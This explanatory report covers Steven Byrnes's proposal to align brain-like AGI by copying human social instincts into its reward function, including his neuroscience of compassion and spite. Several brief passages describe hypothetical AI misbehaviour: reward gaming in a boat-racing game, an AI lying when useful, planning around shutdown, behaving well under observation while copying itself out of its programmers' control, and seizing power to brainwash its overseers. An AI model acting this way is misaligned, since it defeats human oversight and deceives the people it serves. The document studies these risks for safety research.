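# Copying the Brain's Social Instincts into AI as an Approach to Alignment

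## Learned knowledge and built-in drives in brains and AI

Copying the brain's social instincts is a proposed way of making advanced artificial intelligence safe. Its supporters want to find the inborn mechanisms in the human brain that lead people to care about one another, write modified versions of them as code, and build that code into AI systems. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has developed the idea in most detail. He intends it for "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence, not yet built, that would learn and plan by principles similar to the human brain's.

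Copying the brain's social instincts into AI is an approach to the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to try to do what its designers meant it to do. Designers can seldom write down what they mean in a form a computer can check, so they specify something measurable that usually goes along with it. An AI can then achieve the measurable goal without doing what they meant. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) retells a well-known case from a boat-racing video game, in which an AI learned that it could score more by endlessly circling to collect power-ups than by winning the race. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026), part of an online series on brain-like AGI, argues that such accidents get worse as AI grows more capable, because the AI gets better at achieving the unintended goal. Alignment in this sense does not remove every danger,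 because an AI with the right aims can still make mistakes.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves by trial and error. It observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which guides its learning. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. AlphaZero, a chess program, has about the simplest reward function possible, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Chen and Macosko remark that all its superhuman strategy comes from that rule.

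A reward that comes only at the end of a game is hard to learn from, since nothing in it tells the agent which of forty moves earned it. A typical agent therefore also learns a value function, V(s), which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation s. One standard method corrects the estimate after every step by computing an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The estimate V(s) goes up when δ is positive, meaning things went better than expected, and down when δ is negative. Over many games the value of winning spreads backwards from the final position to the one before it, and eventually to positions that merely look promising. An "actor-critic" agent uses δ both to correct the critic, which estimates value, and to train the actor, which picks actions.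 An action becomes more likely if a positive δ followed it. Some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely parallels δ. Adam Marblestone, in the magazine *Asterisk*, credits this finding with making reinforcement learning a useful framework for the brain.

A "model-based" agent also learns a model of the world that predicts the results of its actions. It can then plan by simulating several options, scoring the predicted outcomes with the value function and carrying out the course of action with the best score. Byrnes writes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that the human brain runs some variation on this scheme that nobody has yet invented. A world model alone contains knowledge but no preferences. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the games it plays. If programmers set its reward to zero for every outcome,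 he writes, it would play random moves forever.

### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes distinguishes parts of the brain that "learn from scratch" from parts that don't. A part learns from scratch if its output at the start of life helps the animal no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only through within-lifetime learning, which is learning from an individual's own experience rather than through evolution. He says more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch: the cortex (the folded outer sheet), the striatum beneath it, the amygdala, the cerebellum and some smaller areas. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. He calls most of the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem at the base of the brain, the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits come mostly ready-made from the genes.

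This claim is narrower than the old one that the mind is a blank slate. Genes still specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast each area learns, much as engineers choose a neural network's architecture before they set its initial weights at random. The hippocampus makes the idea easier to accept, because it has an elaborate inherited structure for storing memories but holds almost none at birth.

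In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes (2026) compares the contents of the Steering Subsystem, by contrast, to the lines of tax software that attach a particular form for a particular state. Its rules raise goosebumps when the body is cold, and when the body is undernourished they produce hunger, reward the cortex for getting food, and slow growth. Experience can adjust such rules a little. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive after it wins a series of fights, but Byrnes regards this as closer to a tally than to a body of knowledge.

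Some of the rules act on the body directly. Others send signals to the Learning Subsystem, and the most important signal is reward. This lets similar learning machinery produce very different animals. Marblestone notes that the learning parts of the brain have much the same structure in people and squirrels, yet people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts.

An innate drive is one term of the brain's reward function, such as pain being bad or eating when hungry being good. Social instincts are the innate drives and reactions that concern other people. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) traces compassion, friendship, spite, norm-following and the sense of justice to them. Drives differ from goals such as paying off a mortgage, which nobody is born wanting. A person comes to want that through a combination of innate drives and a great deal of learned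 knowledge about houses and banks, and Byrnes holds that all human wants, including noble ones, arise this way. Chen and Macosko, who adopt his division, agree that compassion and curiosity belong among the drives. They cite rare cases in which electrical stimulation of a patient's midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases show that the regions can trigger such feelings, but not that they are the feelings' ultimate source.

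### Fear of spiders, from eye to idea

Suppose a large spider runs across the floor while someone is daydreaming about a concert. Signals from the eye go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that processes vision more crudely. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that circuits in or near the superior colliculus respond to certain blobs and patterns of movement. They would respond to a harmless centipede but not to a venomous spider that sat still. When they fire, they trigger bodily arousal, turn the eyes and head, and force attention onto what the eyes see, which interrupts the daydream.

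The cortex has a far better concept of a spider, but an inborn reflex cannot use it. The cortex learns this concept during life, and the neurons that will hold it are not fixed in advance, so the genes cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the reaction. Byrnes uses the term "symbol grounding problem" for the general difficulty of getting fixed innate circuits to respond to learned concepts that have no labels the circuits can use.

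Byrnes's solution is what he calls a short-term predictor, a small group of cells in the amygdala or a neighbouring part of the striatum. It receives a broad sample of activity from the cortex and learns to predict one particular brainstem reaction, here the jolt of arousal. While the person looks at the spider, the predictor comes to associate the jolt with whatever the cortex is representing at that moment: the shape of the animal, the web, that corner of the basement. The concert does not become frightening because attention has already moved to the spider. Some weeks later, a friend says that there is a spider behind the chair. The superior colliculus has nothing to respond to, but the word activates the learned concept, which activates the predictor, and the predictor's output triggers the brainstem reaction. The thought of a spider can now set off a reaction that was originally a reflex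 to moving blobs. Byrnes gives a similar but longer explanation of compassion.

It is unclear how much of the fear of spiders and snakes is inborn. Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, showed pictures to six-month-old infants and measured their pupils, which widen with arousal. The pupils widened more for spiders than for flowers and more for snakes than for fish, which the researchers took as support for an evolved readiness to develop the fear. Denzer (2018), in a commentary on the paper, objected that they had offered no zoological or fossil evidence that these animals threatened early humans. Landová, Štolhoferová and colleagues (2023), in *Attentional, emotional, and behavioral response toward spiders, scorpions, crabs, and snakes*, point out that most spiders pose no serious danger, and suspect that scorpions helped to shape the response to spiders.

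The psychologists LoBue, Rakison and DeLoache argue that small children quickly notice snakes and spiders and quickly learn to fear them, but are not born afraid of them. In one study, which the Association for Psychological Science described in *People Aren't Born Afraid of Spiders and Snakes*, three-year-olds picked snakes out of nine photographs faster than they picked out flowers or frogs, and children who feared snakes were no faster than children who did not. This counts against any theory in which the brainstem supplies the complete fear, but Byrnes's theory needs only some inborn reaction for the predictor to learn from. If quick attention is all that is inborn, though, the unpleasantness has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a parent's scream, which Byrnes lists among the cues with an inborn effect.

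### What neuroscientists dispute

The two-subsystem picture is Byrnes's synthesis, and the field has not settled on it. He is unsure whether it counts as mainstream, since few neuroscientists have framed the question as he does. Marblestone, who finds it persuasive, calls it "far from validated in its details".

Researchers disagree most about how much of the cortex is built in. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and Joshua Tenenbaum's school of cognitive science tends to agree. Other researchers speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex resembles a network that starts out partly trained. If either camp is right, some of what makes people kind may depend on inherited structure in the cortex, and copying only the reward function into AI would leave it out.

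Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. The adult cortex handles vision, language and planning with tissue that looks broadly similar throughout, which would make sense if a single learning method were applied to different inputs. Newborns also seem to move mainly under the control of the lower brain; he cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent at birth. Byrnes admits that evidence from newborns can easily mislead. Researchers have disagreed for decades over whether a newborn who sticks out her tongue at an adult is imitating him, and a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Most of Byrnes's confidence comes from how many other facts he finds the hypothesis can explain, and a critic need not share that confidence.

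Chen and Macosko offer a different kind of evidence, from new atlases of the mouse brain that classify cells by the genes they use. The atlases contain thousands of neuron types, with the greatest variety in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and neighbouring deep regions. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but repeat largely the same types. This is what we would expect if the deep regions hold many special-purpose rules while the rest runs a few general learning algorithms on a large scale. The evidence is not decisive, because a cortex made of repeated cell types could still start life with useful connections. Chen and Macosko also did not arrive at this division independently, since they credit Byrnes with the inspiration.

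The boundary of the Learning Subsystem is uncertain. Byrnes at first assigned it the whole telencephalon, the large forebrain region that includes the cortex and striatum, but in 2024 he removed one part, the pallidum. The amygdala is also hard to place. Byrnes counts it among the parts that learn from scratch, yet *Attention selectively enhances collision sensitivity* (2026) lists three rodent circuits for innate defence against fast-approaching objects, and all three run through the amygdala. The same paper notes that much less is known about such circuits in humans, and Byrnes does allow for small exceptions. *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning* (Farrell and Toyoizumi, 2026) divides the brain differently. In its theoretical model, the cortex learns the general structure of an environment while subcortical circuits specialise in learning from reward, so both sides learn.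 The model could fit Byrnes's scheme if those circuits are the striatum, but the division between cortex and subcortex is different from his.

The scheme also resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which evolution added a reasoning brain on top of a reptile's. Byrnes acknowledges the resemblance but rejects that account of how the brain evolved. The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems, and even fruit flies process smells in both a learning centre and a region for innate responses.

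### Evolution, a lifetime and a training run

Arguments about brains and AI often confuse three processes: evolution, learning within a lifetime, and the training of AI models. Evolution produced the taste for sugar because, over many generations, animals whose genes made sweet food pleasant left more descendants. This changed the mix of genes in the population without any individual having to learn anything, and one result was a reward function. Learning within a lifetime starts from that reward function. A child learns that biscuits are sweet and which cupboard holds them, which changes the connections in her brain but not her genes. To train an AI model, engineers choose an architecture and a scoring rule, then run an algorithm that adjusts the model's numerical weights until the scores improve.

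People disagree about whether a training run resembles evolution or childhood. Those who talk of evolutionary pretraining compare it to evolution, which they think gives each newborn a partly trained network. Byrnes compares it to childhood, and compares evolution to the programmers who write the source code. He describes a brain-like AGI that would start with random weights and a reward function, and learn everything it knows from there. He also expects it to keep learning in use, which makes it hard to say when training ends.

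### What it means to copy an instinct

Copying an instinct here means rewriting one part of the brain's reward function as code. Byrnes describes a "reward function slot" in the source code of any brain-like AGI, where the programmers can put whatever they want. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) quotes his plan to reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, "make some edits", and install the result in that slot. The edits matter because human social instincts include spite. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he writes that the reverse-engineering would ideally produce readable pseudocode that fits everyday behaviour, makes evolutionary sense and matches what neurons do. He calls what he has so far a sketch.

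Simulating a scanned brain would reproduce one particular person, memories included, whereas a copied drive carries over nobody's knowledge. Copying a drive also differs from imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce what people say and do but may or may not acquire their motives. Byrnes gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who can correctly answer quiz questions about what is honourable or just but are not moved by the answers. He infers that understanding ethics and wanting to act ethically have separate sources, and he hopes to write down the source of the wanting.

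Byrnes expects that innate circuits help cause people to find kind acts rewarding, but he doesn't expect them to match English words for emotions neatly. The code for these drives would therefore not contain the dictionary concept of altruism. An AI with copied drives would still have to form its own idea of a friend from experience, and what it came to want would depend on both that experience and the drives.

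## The case for starting from human social instincts

Humans are the only general intelligences anyone has observed. Byrnes (2025) points out in *My AGI safety research* that people have social instincts and that at least a few turn out wise and kind. He calls this an existence proof, a real example showing that something is possible. If evolution could produce a kind general intelligence with the help of innate drives, programmers might be able to do it too.

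### The existence argument

A stronger version of the argument, which Byrnes restates in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), concerns the future of humanity as a whole. If humans can do things that eventually lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. If humans can't, the outcome is bad whatever anyone builds. Either way, making AIs human-like does not prevent a good future that people could otherwise have had.

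Some people act well, but this helps programmers only if innate drives are part of the reason. If kindness came almost entirely from upbringing, copying those drives into an AI would reproduce very little of it. Byrnes thinks innate drives contribute. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that organise parenting and sociable behaviour, as other groups organise aggression, and he expects the same is true of humans.

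The premise that sufficiently human-like AIs could also act well is harder to apply. An AI with the same learning algorithm, the same drives and a similar life would presumably behave much as a person does, unless living tissue has some special role. However, programmers will only approximate these conditions, and the argument includes no measure of how close the approximation must be.

The premise that no plan helps if humans cannot reach a good future depends on what counts as humans reaching it. Byrnes's 2025 wording concerns whether humans can develop "a system" that leads there. If that includes any AI that people might build, the premise is true almost by definition. If it includes only what people could achieve without an AI better than themselves, the premise is doubtful, because a machine with better aims than any human's might succeed where people fail. The broad reading is safer,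 but it weakens the inference from humans to human-like AIs. People may be able to reach a good future only slowly, by arguing with and restraining one another, and a human-like AI that quickly gained power over everyone else would no longer be part of that process.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only that a good result is possible, and human cruelty shows that a bad one is possible too. Byrnes accepts that some people make the future worse, and infers that AI designers need a detailed theory of why adults differ in character. His next project is to explain the research on human personality by differences in the strength of people's innate drives. Designers could then aim for an AI that resembles people who care about finding the truth and respect others' preferences.

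### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes sees two broad ways to give a brain-like AGI good motives. On the path he calls "controlled AGI", designers decide what the AI should want and try to make it want that. The goal might be as narrow as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, or as wide as working out a person's deepest values and acting on them. Most published ideas for making AGI safe belong here. (The name has nothing to do with "AI control", a separate research programme on containing AIs that may be untrustworthy.)

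In the approach Steven Byrnes calls "social-instinct AGI", designers write innate drives modelled on human ones, preferably without the lust for power or the pleasure in other people's misfortunes, and give the AI suitable experience. The AI's goals develop from these drives and experiences, so the designers might not know in advance whether it would take up medicine or mathematics. They would trust it because they understood the process that formed its goals.

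Byrnes trusts a process more than a goal because he does not know how to install a goal worth trusting. He has ideas for installing goals that are simple, concrete or immediately checkable. Suppose an AI's only goal is to please the people who read its advice, and they ask it how to make later, more powerful AIs safe. It would write whatever plan they found most convincing. Byrnes notes that AI safety experts disagree with one another, so wrong plans must already have convinced some of them. An AI that aimed at their long-term satisfaction would be worse, since it could secure that by seizing power and brainwashing them. Most people asked for advice would neither write just to please nor seize power and brainwash their readers, and they behave this way without anyone having written down a definition of honesty.

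Byrnes nonetheless recommended work on both paths, for three reasons. First, designers can combine them. They could use the tools of controlled AGI to debug an AI with social instincts, and they could add human-like drives to an AI with a fixed task as a safeguard against wildly unexpected behaviour. Second, nobody knows whether either path is feasible, though Byrnes was somewhat more hopeful about social instincts because nature contains no example of a controlled AGI. Third, nobody yet knows which path is more desirable, and research on each should clarify its advantages and drawbacks. For instance, if AI were to replace humanity altogether, he might prefer successors with something like human instincts, though he said he had not thought about this much.

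His view of the two paths has since become gloomier. By the end of 2025 he saw them as points on one spectrum, and wrote, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks." He worried that goals installed in a controlled AGI would not survive as it kept learning and found new options, and that its motives would be unlike those of any agent that has ever existed. His greatest worry about social instincts was that they might have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society, where power is roughly balanced. In 2026 he described himself as much more pessimistic about the controlled path. Competition threatens both paths, because firms would feel pressure to loosen the controls that slow down a controlled AGI, and to replace generous social-instinct AGIs with selfish ones.

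### Two arguments that the AI would be safe

Byrnes distinguishes an easy and a hard way to argue that a social-instinct AGI will behave as its designers hope. The easy argument is that the AI is within the human range in every respect. If that were true, everything people have observed about humans would apply to it, and nobody would need a theory of why humans behave as they do. Hospitals rely on roughly this reasoning when they hire nurses.

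The hard argument requires a theory of how innate drives combine with experience to produce moral intuitions. The theory would have to be detailed enough to predict the result of a combination that has never occurred in a human. Designers could then pick a combination whose predicted result they liked. Byrnes compares the missing theory to a whole textbook that nobody has written yet.

Only the hard argument is available, because the AI is sure to fall outside the human range somewhere. It is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Neuroscientists are also unlikely to decipher every relevant circuit, so its drives will be an incomplete copy of human ones. Byrnes thinks it more realistic to hope that they will understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 per cent of human social behaviour. The AI might also have ten times as many simulated neurons as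 a human skull could hold. Designers would leave the human range deliberately if they removed spite or raised compassion above any human level, and the more they improved on human nature, the less they could predict about the result from their experience of humans.

This weakens the existence argument, which depends on the AI being sufficiently human-like. The easy argument would have shown that a particular AI met that condition. Without it, kind people still show that a general intelligence can be kind, and they give researchers something to study, but they don't guarantee that any particular machine will be kind. Byrnes expects some further evidence from testing the AI in a closed environment and inspecting its internal workings, but doubts that these would be enough by themselves. He still sees an advantage in staying close to the human pattern, because designers can then draw on human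 experience when imagining what might go wrong.

### The situation Byrnes plans for

In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes imagines a future in which somebody has discovered how the cortex and related areas produce intelligence, has built a working AI on the same principles, and now asks him what code to write for the reward function, the training and the tests. The AI is already powerful, and its makers could easily make it far more powerful. It pursues its reward, or something close to it, with complete indifference to people, and it lies when lying helps. The programmers have noticed this and do not know how to fix it.

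He also assumes that such an AI needs far less computing power than most people expect, even to learn from scratch. Developers could then run one experiment after another, and governments would find it extremely hard to keep track. He assumes other groups are at most a year or two behind, and perhaps only a few months, because most groups now working towards brain-like AI, including his own employer, believe in publishing their ideas and code promptly. In this scenario, campaigns to pause AI development have already failed. Byrnes would welcome a successful pause but does not expect one.

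The existence argument assumes only that the AI is brain-like and that somebody has to write its reward function. The other assumptions, that the AI needs little computing power and that its developers have close rivals, rule out slower plans. With more time, the world might agree on a halt, or neuroscientists might learn to scan and simulate whole human brains before anyone builds a brain-like AGI. Byrnes would prefer that brain simulation came first. Someone who expects powerful AI to require enormous data centres, which inspectors can find, therefore has less reason to settle for his plan. Byrnes thinks the scenario would probably end in human extinction, and offers the plan as the least bad he knows.

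When pressed, Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent brain-like AGI will appear in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could be sooner or later. He doubts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to AGI as he defines it. Marblestone, an ally, writes in *Asterisk* that if they do lead to it, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

### A field of reward function design

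Byrnes cannot yet say what to put in the reward function, and he appeals for help in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025). The reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code, but swapping AlphaZero's rewards for winning and losing is enough to make the same program very good at losing.

Finding the right reward function is difficult partly because the function can respond only to what it detects. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same in practice, because either one applies only when something detects the lie. An AI trained on either could learn to be honest or to lie more carefully.

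Developers handle such problems today by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, and if they dislike the result, they switch it off, change the reward function or the training, and start again. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that this method will work for a good while and then fail disastrously. An AI that plans well enough will foresee that its programmers might switch it off, and will plan around that. It might behave well under observation while copying itself to computers they do not control. Researchers would have to find a good reward function before that point, since they might not get another attempt afterwards. Byrnes hopes that worried programmers will then find something useful in the published literature.

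Researchers have so far written little about what an AI's reward function should be. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook spends a few paragraphs on this question and the rest on how to maximise the reward. He sees the same imbalance among neuroscientists who work on AI. Nearly all of them study how the brain learns from reward and ignore the hypothalamus and brainstem circuits that determine what is rewarding. Some prominent AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver, do discuss the question. Byrnes considers their proposals cursory and fatally flawed, but credits them for making any.

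The field could build on existing methods for rewarding an agent's curiosity, adding rewards for intermediate steps so that it learns faster ("reward shaping"), and inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour ("inverse reinforcement learning"). Byrnes wants dozens more ideas of this kind. He rates the programme four stars out of five, and gives five to any part of it that aims directly at alignment. He also thinks the field lacks the theoretical language to explain how human social instincts have the effects they do, so he wants that language to develop alongside the neuroscience.

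One reader of his appeal replied that developers of language models also need a field of reward function design. They train their models with rewards, which often come from a second model that judges answers against a written set of principles. The reader saw little theoretical work on how a different reward would change the results. If that is right, the field would be useful even if nobody builds a brain-like AGI.

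### Earlier proposals and allies

Before Byrnes, David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly reached a similar position in their 2017 paper *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*. They argued that comparison with humans is appropriate, and indeed crucial to safety, for neuromorphic AI, which imitates the essential computations of human thought, although people often warn against expecting an AI to behave like a human. They suggested that basic drives towards social interaction might help to make such an AI friendly to humans. They wanted people to install these drives and then raise the AI much as they would a child.

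*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that proponents thought designers could use existing knowledge of human drives to anticipate dangers and plan the AI's training. But it adds that an AI merely inspired by the brain may be less safe than an exact copy of a human brain, because it may have lost whatever safeguards the copy would keep. One of the paper's co-authors has since given up on the approach, arguing that people themselves do not behave reliably well outside the society they are used to.

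Jilk still defends the approach in a later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, as a "devil you know" strategy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested in his book *Superintelligence* that neuromorphic AI might be the most dangerous kind. Jilk replies that the book dates from a time when researchers still hoped to prove an AI safe. If no such proof is possible for any AGI, he argues, it is better to build the kind of mind that people have the most experience with. He does not regard the lack of a single fixed goal as a defect, because people call someone who pursues one goal without mercy a sociopath, and parents do not know what goals their children will have either.

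A commenter on the essay objected that a mind could be very close to human and still be dangerous. Some human minds produce paranoid conspiracy theories, and an AI with such a mind would produce them millions of times faster. Human institutions cope with the occasional dangerous person because sane people outnumber dangerous ones and can stop them, but sane people might not be able to stop a fast and powerful AI. Familiarity with human minds therefore helps designers recognise a dangerous character, but they would still need to know how to avoid creating one. Byrnes commented that anyone the essay persuades should next work out the human social instincts in enough detail to write them as source code.

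Marblestone, who comes to the subject from neuroscience, divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected training signals. Since 2016 he has argued that evolution probably equipped the brain with many specialised training signals. He proposes a "neuroscience of alignment", in which researchers would compare the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. They would try to imitate how the brain teaches itself rather than copy it exactly. He warns that this would probably require very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not help anyone steer a superintelligence.

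### The risk of publishing a recipe

If Byrnes succeeds, he will have published instructions for giving a machine human social drives. A reader asked him whether this might speed up the development of socially skilled AI, or lead to suffering on an enormous scale. The reader imagined a careless developer who installs the published drives, believing the AI needs nothing else. An AI indifferent to people might kill them but would have no particular reason to keep them alive and miserable, while an AI whose drives respond to human feelings in slightly the wrong way might have such a reason.

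Byrnes replied that the reward function has little to do with how capable an AI is. High-functioning sociopaths lack normal social instincts and can be very skilled with people. An intelligent agent can learn how a person works, and manipulate that person, the same way it can learn to operate a car engine. He allows that curiosity, which is part of the reward function, probably does make an AI more capable. He also allows that explaining social instincts may require describing the brain's learning algorithm in detail, in which case he would probably withhold the dangerous parts.

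The 2017 paper gives some reason for doubt here, since Jilk and his co-authors thought social drives might be essential to the development of intelligence. If so, a recipe for the drives would help people build capable AI as well as kind AI. Sociopaths are good but not conclusive evidence against the idea that intelligence requires social drives, because Byrnes believes they do have some social instincts, only very different ones.

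On the risk of mass suffering, Byrnes asked what would happen if nobody worked out the human social instincts. He expects that programmers would still give AIs motives with some vague, distorted relation to human values, rather than random goals, and he would prefer that they understood what they were doing. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of carelessness but a weaker one to the fear of malice, because in Byrnes's own theory the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering is sympathy with its sign reversed. He suggests that designers fix the setting so that the AI never treats anyone as an enemy, but somebody who wanted a cruel machine could set it the other way. Byrnes believes that publication would reduce the risk of mass suffering on balance, though he says that the considerations are hard to quantify and that reasonable people can disagree about them.

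## How the brain might produce compassion and the wish for approval

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposed a preliminary hypothesis about how circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem lead one person to care what another feels. He posted a third version in May 2026. He is sure of the innate detectors and learned predictors that the hypothesis starts from, and fairly confident about how the brain reads another person's feelings. He is much less confident about the circuits he proposes for particular instincts, which he calls "oversimplified at best".

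### The symbol grounding problem

Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that implies the listener is stupid, and the remark stings. In Byrnes's theory, the sting comes from an innate drive, so the cortical activity that represents the remark must somehow trigger a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. The symbol grounding problem is harder here than for spiders, because a brainstem circuit can detect something that moves like a spider, but insults have no shape or sound in common.

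In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of his online series, Byrnes argues that the genes can't connect the right neurons to the circuit for Rita's remark, just as they couldn't for the idea of a spider. Learning can't find the connection unaided either, because a learning algorithm needs some signal of when it is right, and the source of that signal still has to be explained. The genes do reserve some areas of cortex for vision and others for hearing, but this helps only a little. Hearing that Xiu finds someone attractive and hearing that Fang does involve the same sense and the same sorts of concept, yet they may cause very different feelings.

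Byrnes thinks the problem has a solution, and he assembles one from parts, most of which also serve other purposes. He concedes that there might be no solution, in which case the cortex does not learn from scratch. Psychologists who believe the cortex contains inborn social knowledge would accept that conclusion.

### From faces to the thought of a friend

Almost all animals treat their own species differently from everything else, since they must mate, fight rivals and raise young. Byrnes infers that the brain has inborn detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. He compares them to the spider detectors in or near the superior colliculus. He proposes that they all switch on one signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which he labels "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species) and this report calls the person signal. He does not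 know exactly where the signal is, but guesses that it is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where many small cell groups take part in social behaviour.

The detectors respond only when somebody is present, but people also react to the thought of an absent friend. Byrnes explains this with the short-term predictor, the small group of cells that learns to link the idea of a spider to sudden arousal. A predictor of the person signal would learn which activity in the cortex goes with the presence of other people, so that a letter or a memory could later switch the signal on.

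In simplified form, a predictor learns by this rule:

change in a connection = η × (actual signal − predicted signal) × input

The input is activity from the cortex, and η is the learning rate, which sets how much one experience alters the connection. Byrnes assumes the brainstem can change η from moment to moment. For example, a predictor that receives visual information would learn only while attention is on what the eyes see. During a daydream it would still produce an output, but η would be zero and the connection would not change. If a spider interrupted the daydream, attention would return to what the eyes see and η would rise again.

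This filter is imperfect. If the spider runs along an old exercise bike, the predictor may also form a weak link between exercise bikes and danger. Later encounters with harmless bikes would remove that link. Byrnes suspects that acetylcholine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, helps control attention and perhaps the learning rate, but he leaves the details open.

### Reading another person's feelings

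The parts described so far could register that someone is present or in mind, but not how that person feels. Byrnes proposes that the brain fills this gap by briefly reusing circuits trained on one's own feelings. His example is an employee's view of Zoe, a tyrannical boss.

The employee's cortex has concepts of stress, pleasure and pain, which he learned partly through interoception, the sensing of his own body's state. Normally his concept of stress is active when his own body is stressed. Byrnes suggests that when Zoe comes into view, the person signal turns his attention away from his body's signals for a fraction of a second. During that time, these concepts don't have to match his body, and they take whatever state best fits the rest of his thoughts. He is thinking about Zoe, because the detectors have also drawn his eyes and attention to her. If she is clenching her jaw, and he has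 learned that a clenched jaw goes with stress, his concept of stress becomes active.

The hypothalamus still cannot use this concept, which is an unlabelled pattern in the cortex, so a predictor has to translate it. Byrnes supposes that the brain has at least two predictors for arousal. One uses what the employee sees, and it learns that a visit from Zoe usually means stress for him. The other uses his concepts of feeling, and it learns only while he is attending to his own body. It learns that his body is stressed when the concept of stress is active, and it then also responds when the concept is active because of Zoe. Since the person signal is on at that moment, the hypothalamus can treat this second output as an estimate of Zoe's feelings, while the first predictor supplies the employee's own reaction to the meeting.

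The scheme fails if the second predictor learns all the time. Watching a stranger get punched in the stomach resembles being punched, so the predictor at first outputs, to use invented numbers, 0.5 on a scale where 1 means real pain. The observer feels no blow, so the correct output is 0. If each such event removed a fifth of the error, the output would fall to 0.4, then 0.32, and after ten events to about 0.05, so the observer would barely respond to other people's pain. The response persists if the learning rate η is zero whenever the observer's attention is not on their own body.

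Byrnes calls this brief reading a "transient empathetic simulation", though he says the term may overstate it, since it requires only a learned association between Zoe and a feeling. Everyday empathy is slower, often takes effort, and makes the observer share the feeling, whereas a transient simulation is involuntary and need not lead to kindness. For example, an angry person who senses that his opponent is calm may become angrier.

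Byrnes concludes that social instincts react directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. The hypothalamus has signals for arousal, pain and body temperature. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the employee can imagine what she sees, but nothing in the hypothalamus corresponds to a saxophone.

Blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, so Byrnes doubts that the main explanation is the simpler theory that the brainstem recognises smiles and tears by their appearance.

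### The compassion/spite circuit

Byrnes builds his main example of a social instinct from these parts. When the person signal is on and the predictor's output indicates pleasure or displeasure, the circuit registers that the other person seems to feel good or bad. A signal he calls "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" then determines whether that feeling is rewarding or unpleasant for the observer. The observer's feeling has the same sign as a friend's, which produces compassion, but the opposite sign to an enemy's, which produces spite and pleasure in the enemy's misfortunes.

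Byrnes has not worked out the other circuits that the friend-or-enemy signal depends on. He suggests that the signal comes partly from ordinary association. For example, a hungry person would come to link someone who brings them food with something good, which would shift the signal towards "friend".

The strength of the reaction depends on the observer's own arousal, a brief surge of alertness on noticing or recognising somebody. In Byrnes's example, a person may feel equally warm towards a neighbour and a boss but react more strongly to the boss's mood, because more is at stake. He thinks the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem, controls this surge, which can rise and fall within half a second.

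The simplest way to combine these signals is to multiply them:

reward = P × F × A

The observer's reward is P × F × A. P is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, from +1 to −1. F runs from +1 for a close friend to −1 for a bitter enemy, and A is arousal, with 1 as a typical value. The numbers in this example are made up. If a friend breaks an ankle, P is −0.8, F is +0.5 and A is 1. The reward is −0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.4, which is a punishment, and learning from it makes the observer want the friend's pain to stop. If an enemy has the same accident, F is −0.5 and the reward is −0.8 × −0.5 × 1 = +0.4. If the injured person matters more to the observer and A is 1.5, the rewards become −0.6 for the friend and +0.6 for the enemy.

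Byrnes does not think the real interaction is purely multiplicative. Under the formula above, someone whose feelings seem neutral produces no reward, however high the arousal. He believes that very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, as when a person feels overwhelmed, because the brain treats a high-stakes situation as bad unless it has evidence that things are going well. He also expects friend and enemy to involve two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as hunger and fullness neurons do, rather than a single scale. Each group would have its own effects, with physical attack at the enemy extreme.

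### Reward from a thought

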